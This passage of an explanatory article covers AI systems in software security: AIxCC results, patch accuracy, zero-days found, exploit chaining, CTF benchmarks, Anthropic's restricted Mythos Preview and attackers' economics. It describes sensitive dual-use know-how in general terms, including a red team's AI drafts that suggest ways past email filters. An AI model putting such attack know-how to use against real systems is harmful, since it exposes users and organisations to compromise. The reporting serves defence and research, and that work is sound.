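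To find out how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues tried simpler tools on all 63 flaws in laboratory conditions. Fuzzing on many processor cores found 34 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C and only four of the 23 in Java. Given a working proof for each flaw, Atlantis's MultiRetrieval agent correctly repaired 31, and Claude Code repaired 33. A system that reliably did only this much would have finished in the top three.

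That makes Team Atlanta's margin look more like a result of good engineering than of advanced methods. Its lead came mainly from the last five phases, which included projects such as Wireshark and systemd. The organisers had planted easy-to-find flaws in these projects to test patching and the ability to tell similar flaws apart. Many rival systems missed flaws there that ordinary fuzzing could have found.

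Elsewhere, six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Of the 22 different flaws in this group, 15 were in tasks about a recent change. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models, which could analyse the change and generate an input to trigger the flaw. Some of these inputs had to match a complicated text pattern or survive decompression, which random changes rarely manage. Atlantis and 42-b3yond-6ug also used directed fuzzing, which steers a fuzzer towards chosen code, but it found no flaws in these tasks that the other teams missed. The language models' contribution is inferred, because nobody has rerun the systems with one component removed at a time.

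The finalists also repaired 16 flaws that neither simple agent repaired. Experts read the agents' patches that had passed the automatic tests and found between 38% and 46% of them wrong. The study reports a patch accuracy of 83.8% for Atlantis.

Running many tasks at once also had a drawback. MultiRetrieval could repair one Wireshark flaw in the laboratory, but Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per flaw in the final, and building Wireshark took most of that time. Every finalist and both simple agents failed on the same seven Java flaws. Four of these were infinite loops, for which the error report gives little indication of where the mistake is.

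### Flaws that nobody planted

Unlike the semifinal, the final gave points for zero-days. DARPA announced 18 across all the teams, six in C and 12 in Java. Team Atlanta credits Atlantis with six, three in C and three in Java, but doesn't make clear whether these include the SQLite flaw from the semifinal.

The total has since risen. Zhang and colleagues count 25, and Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that specialists who checked the finds before reporting them to maintainers reproduced 27. Not all of these were security problems. The Apache POI project, for example, tells users to expect any kind of error when they process a document, so by its standards an input that merely causes an error is not a vulnerability.

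The technical report describes three zero-days besides the semifinal one. Two are in LSM1, an optional storage extension for SQLite, which was not among the final's projects. In one of these, the most serious of the four, the extension can keep using the memory that held a value after releasing it, if a query looks up a second key. Taesoo Kim and colleagues showed that an attacker could use this to learn where things are in the program's memory, which often helps in building an exploit. The other LSM1 flaw causes a crash when two tables refer to the same file by different paths, because closing one table empties the file while the other is still using it.

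The third is in Apache Commons Compress. A crafted ZIP file can make two entries in its decompression table point to each other, and the library then follows them in a loop until it tries to write before the start of an array. According to the report, this could corrupt memory in languages that don't check array bounds. Java checks them, so the result here is an error that may stop the application.

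### After the competition

The rules required every finalist to release its system as open source. Four teams did so on the day of the results, and the others followed. But the released version of Atlantis needed a large cloud installation, which most open-source maintainers don't have. Team Atlanta promised a version that would run on a single workstation. It also gave $2 million, half its prize, to a Georgia Tech laboratory for further research and for running Atlantis on open-source projects.

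Much of the later work has gone into OSS-CRS, a common framework for running such systems outside the contest. The Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, adopted it in 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). Team Atlanta has used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP and the caching software memcached. Woeste reports that nine of these have fixes, and that maintainers have confirmed eight more and are working on them. The Fuzzing Brain team reports that its own system has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and that 36 of them are already patched.

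People still check the results. OpenSSF helps validate reports and patches before they reach maintainers, and it cites the OSS-CRS team's manual review of 630 AI-generated patches as evidence that this checking is necessary.

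## What has Yun said about AI in attack and defence, and how does it compare with the evidence?

On 21 August 2024, after Team Atlanta had qualified for the AIxCC final, Yun said, "It seems DARPA wants to test AI that hacks like a human." Asia Business Daily reported the remark in *KAIST-Inclusive Consortium Advances to Finals of US AI Security Competition* (2024), which spells the name Insoo Yoon. Yun also said that the problems were much harder than in earlier competitions, and that he expected the final to add more programming languages and operating systems.

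The forecast about languages was wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a contest on C and Java projects, and the semifinal had already used both languages. The guess about human hackers was partly right. In AIxCC, a proof of vulnerability only had to trigger the flaw. Teams did not have to write an exploit, the further step a human attacker would take to turn the flaw into control over the target.

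When the team won a year later, Yun said in KAIST's *Team Atlanta, with Professor Insu Yun's Team, wins AIxCC Final* that the victory put Korean research at the highest level in the world, and promised more work combining AI and security to protect the country and the wider world. Yun did not predict in that statement whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. Taesoo Kim, from Georgia Tech (2025), described hackers who began the contest as "AI skeptics" and came to believe in language models, but this may or may not describe Yun.

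### What an exploit takes beyond a crash

Yun has done the rest of the job by hand. Yun's own page lists wins in 2015 and 2018 at the DEF CON CTF, a leading capture-the-flag contest, and in 2020 at Pwn2Own, for breaking into Apple's Safari browser. CTF teams attack programs in which the organisers have built a way in, while Pwn2Own entrants have to find their own way into ordinary commercial products.

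KAIST Hacking Lab's *Publications* lists a talk from the same year, "Compromising the macOS kernel through Safari by chaining six vulnerabilities". Anyone who controls the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the computer.

One flaw is rarely enough to take over a computer through its browser. A crash usually means that a program has read or written memory it shouldn't have, and an attacker can cause one without understanding it. To take control, the attacker has to control what the program writes and where, on a system that shuffles its memory layout to make this difficult. Because any web page could be hostile, a browser also runs the page's code in a sandbox, a process with few permissions, so an attacker who controls that process still can't read the user's files. Getting out of the sandbox usually takes another flaw, and taking over the kernel may take several more.

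The steps also have to work together. If each of six steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). A fuzzer, by contrast, can run a program a billion times and needs only one crash. Long chains also help the defender somewhat, because fixing any one of the six flaws breaks the attack until the attacker finds a replacement.

Yun's group helped to build a repair system, and it also studies how to automate attacks. Yun names automatic exploit generation as a research interest. ArcHeap automated one small part of it, the search for ways to abuse a memory allocator. The lab's 2025 papers include CROSS-X, an attack on the Linux kernel described in its title as "generalized and stable", and a paper on generating attacks against a type of automated cryptocurrency exchange.

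### Hacking contests as a test of AI

CTFusion, which KAIST Hacking Lab lists under a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, is a benchmark for LLM agents based on CTF contests. A CTF has an advantage over AIxCC as a test of attack because the agent normally gets the secret string only by breaking in. The score therefore counts working attacks, and a computer can mark it.

But a CTF challenge is designed to have a solution that people can find during a contest. Somebody looking for a way into Safari doesn't know whether one exists or how hard it would be to find. Players often publish their solutions afterwards, so a model's training data may include the answers to old challenges. CTF targets also usually have no security staff watching them. A high score on a CTF benchmark would therefore be good evidence that an agent can exploit a flaw in a small program known to contain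 one, but much weaker evidence that it could get into a company's network and stay there unnoticed.

Developers also train models on this kind of problem. Park Se-jun, chief executive of the security company Theori, which came third in AIxCC, said in December 2026 that Theori was training a Korean security model by having it solve hacking problems (박, 2026, *박세준 티오리 대표 "AI 공격 비용 하락, 이젠 모두가 표적"*). This may well make the model better at hacking, but it could also make it better at contests than at anything else.

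### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic confirmed the existence of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and decided not to release it to the public. *Shaking Pandora's Box* (2026), an account from Louisiana State University, attributes the decision to fear of misuse. Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software.

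According to BizHankook's *The Spreading 'Mythos-class' AI*, the programme found more than 10,000 flaws in under a month. That number is hard to interpret because it depends on how much code the organisations searched and what they counted as a flaw. It also comes without a comparison on the same code with older tools such as fuzzers, which produce long lists as well.

A count of flaws also doesn't show how many the model could exploit, and AIxCC did not include exploitation. LSU says Mythos Preview has extraordinary potential for attack as well as defence. If that is right, Yun's phrase about AI that hacks like a human fits the model better than it fitted the contest.

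The missing step also limits what the AIxCC results can show about the balance between attack and defence. The contest measured how well AI could find and repair flaws in 2025, but not how quickly the same systems could have turned those flaws into working attacks.

The restriction gave defenders a limited amount of time. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so the public didn't get unrestricted access to the same hacking ability. But from then on, the protection depended on those safeguards as well as on Anthropic's choice of customers.

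### Is finding a flaw still half the battle?

Team Atlanta's website lists two undated posts about patching under Yun's name. *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* says finding vulnerabilities is "only half the battle", since somebody has to patch a flaw to stop attackers from exploiting it. It also gives a more practical reason for working on patches, which is their higher reward in the contest. *Every Patch Agent has its Own Story (1)*, which the site also lists under Haein Lee, a doctoral student in Yun's lab, explains why the team wanted its agents to differ. Both posts describe the team's reasoning, so neither is a personal statement by Yun.

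The real software flaws found in the contest support the point about repair. Slides from the AIxCC results ceremony give an average time to patch of 45 minutes, but the teams patched only 11 of the 18 zero-days then announced. They patched none of the six in C. The 11 they patched were all in Java, and three of those had no proof of vulnerability.

Agents have improved since then. In the earlier test, Claude Code, running a model from early 2025, correctly repaired 33 of the contest's 63 planted flaws. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* repeats that test and reports that by early 2026 the best setups correctly repaired about 45. Among patches that passed the automatic checks, the share that was actually correct rose from about 62% to about 80%.

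Dividing the repairs by those shares gives a rough idea of where the gain came from:

33 / 0.62 ≈ 53 passing patches in the earlier test

45 / 0.80 ≈ 56 passing patches in early 2026

So the newer agents got only about three more patches past the automatic checks, while the number of wrong patches among them fell from about 20 to 11. An evaluation that counted only passing patches would have missed most of the progress. (These are estimates from rounded figures, and the best results on the two measures may come from different setups.)

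Team Atlanta ran each setup only once because people had to check the patches by hand, so small differences between setups mean little. The newer models' training data may also have included material about these flaws. Still, 45 is well above the 31 that Atlantis's own MultiRetrieval agent scored in the earlier laboratory test. That weakens the case for elaborate custom agents, at least when the computer has a working proof and the build doesn't fail. Better models may have contributed more than variety did, although the test doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it.

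Even at a rate of one in five, wrong patches that pass every test are a serious problem, because a maintainer can close the report and leave the flaw in place. Kim and colleagues, with Yun as last author, wrote in their January 2026 paper on the patching system that continuous fuzzing finds large numbers of vulnerabilities while repair "remains largely manual". They added that researchers had designed most automatic repair systems for a single run on a fixed benchmark. A fuzzing service keeps sending new crashes, including duplicates, and its builds sometimes break.

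### Who gains while patches wait?

When DARPA announced the results, it argued that the contest's technology would give defenders an edge. Existing ways of finding and fixing flaws are slow and expensive and depend on a limited workforce, it said, while adversaries use AI to strengthen their attacks. DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that put the technology into software relevant to critical infrastructure. A speaker on DARPA's podcast emphasised repair over discovery, as the Team Atlanta posts do, because there are more flaws than people can handle.

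Anthropic, which sells the models involved, has published a more recent version of the argument. In *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code*, Yan (2026) explains how a security team can use such a model, drawing on work with Mythos Preview on Mozilla's Firefox browser. The team works out which threats matter, sets up an isolated copy of the software, and has agents look for flaws. It then verifies, ranks and patches what they find. Yan stresses that engineers' attention is scarce, so verification should include a test that reproduces the exploit.

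Here the ability to attack helps the defender. With APISan, a person had to sort the real bugs from the false alarms, but an agent that demonstrates an attack proves that the flaw is real. A failed attack doesn't prove that the report was a false alarm, because the agent may not have been good enough to exploit the flaw.

A fix to the source code doesn't protect users until they install the update. Attackers can also find the flaw by comparing the old version with the patched one. Suppose the slowest users take 30 days to install an update and an attacker needs 25 days to build an exploit from it. Those users are exposed for five days. If AI cuts the attacker's work to one day, they are exposed for 29. Writing the patch in 45 minutes instead of a week doesn't shorten that period, because the users' delay and the attacker's work both start when the patch comes out.

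In a report by 김 (2026), *이상근 교수 "명령 한 줄로 누구나 해킹하는 시대 올 것"*, Professor Lee Sang-geun said that the average time from disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation used to be 2.3 years and is now about minus eight hours, meaning that attacks begin before the flaw is public. This average leaves out flaws that nobody exploits, and it can also fall because attackers use more zero-days, with or without AI. If attacks do start before disclosure, installing patches faster is only a partial answer. Defenders would also have to find the flaws earlier, which is an argument for the cheap discovery that DARPA and Anthropic promote.

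Park goes further than Lee about who is at risk. 박 reports Park's view that attacks have become so cheap that every organisation and every asset is now a target. Theori sells security, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the basic reasoning is sound. An attacker who pays for days of expert work has to choose victims worth the expense. Lower costs make smaller victims worth attacking, and these often have nobody to install updates.

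An anonymous member of the red team at KT, a Korean telecoms company, gave a more detailed account that December in an interview with 안 (2026), *화이트해커의 경고 "AI, 해커 대체할 수준까지 성장할 것"*. The red team tests the company's defences by attacking them. Two people used to spend two to three days or more preparing the emails, web pages and supporting systems for a phishing exercise for staff. With AI, a usable draft took one to two hours, and the model's output also included suggestions for getting past the email filter.

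The KT expert thought that getting inside a company or around complex defences still takes skill and experience, even with AI, though AI may eventually replace the hackers themselves. The expert also worried that AI can speed up the search for ways to combine flaws that look minor on their own. Yun's Safari attack also depended on a chain of flaws, but they were all in one company's products. In an attack on a business, the chain may include a supplier's account or a stolen password, and an attacker who can log in as an ordinary user may not need an unpatched flaw.
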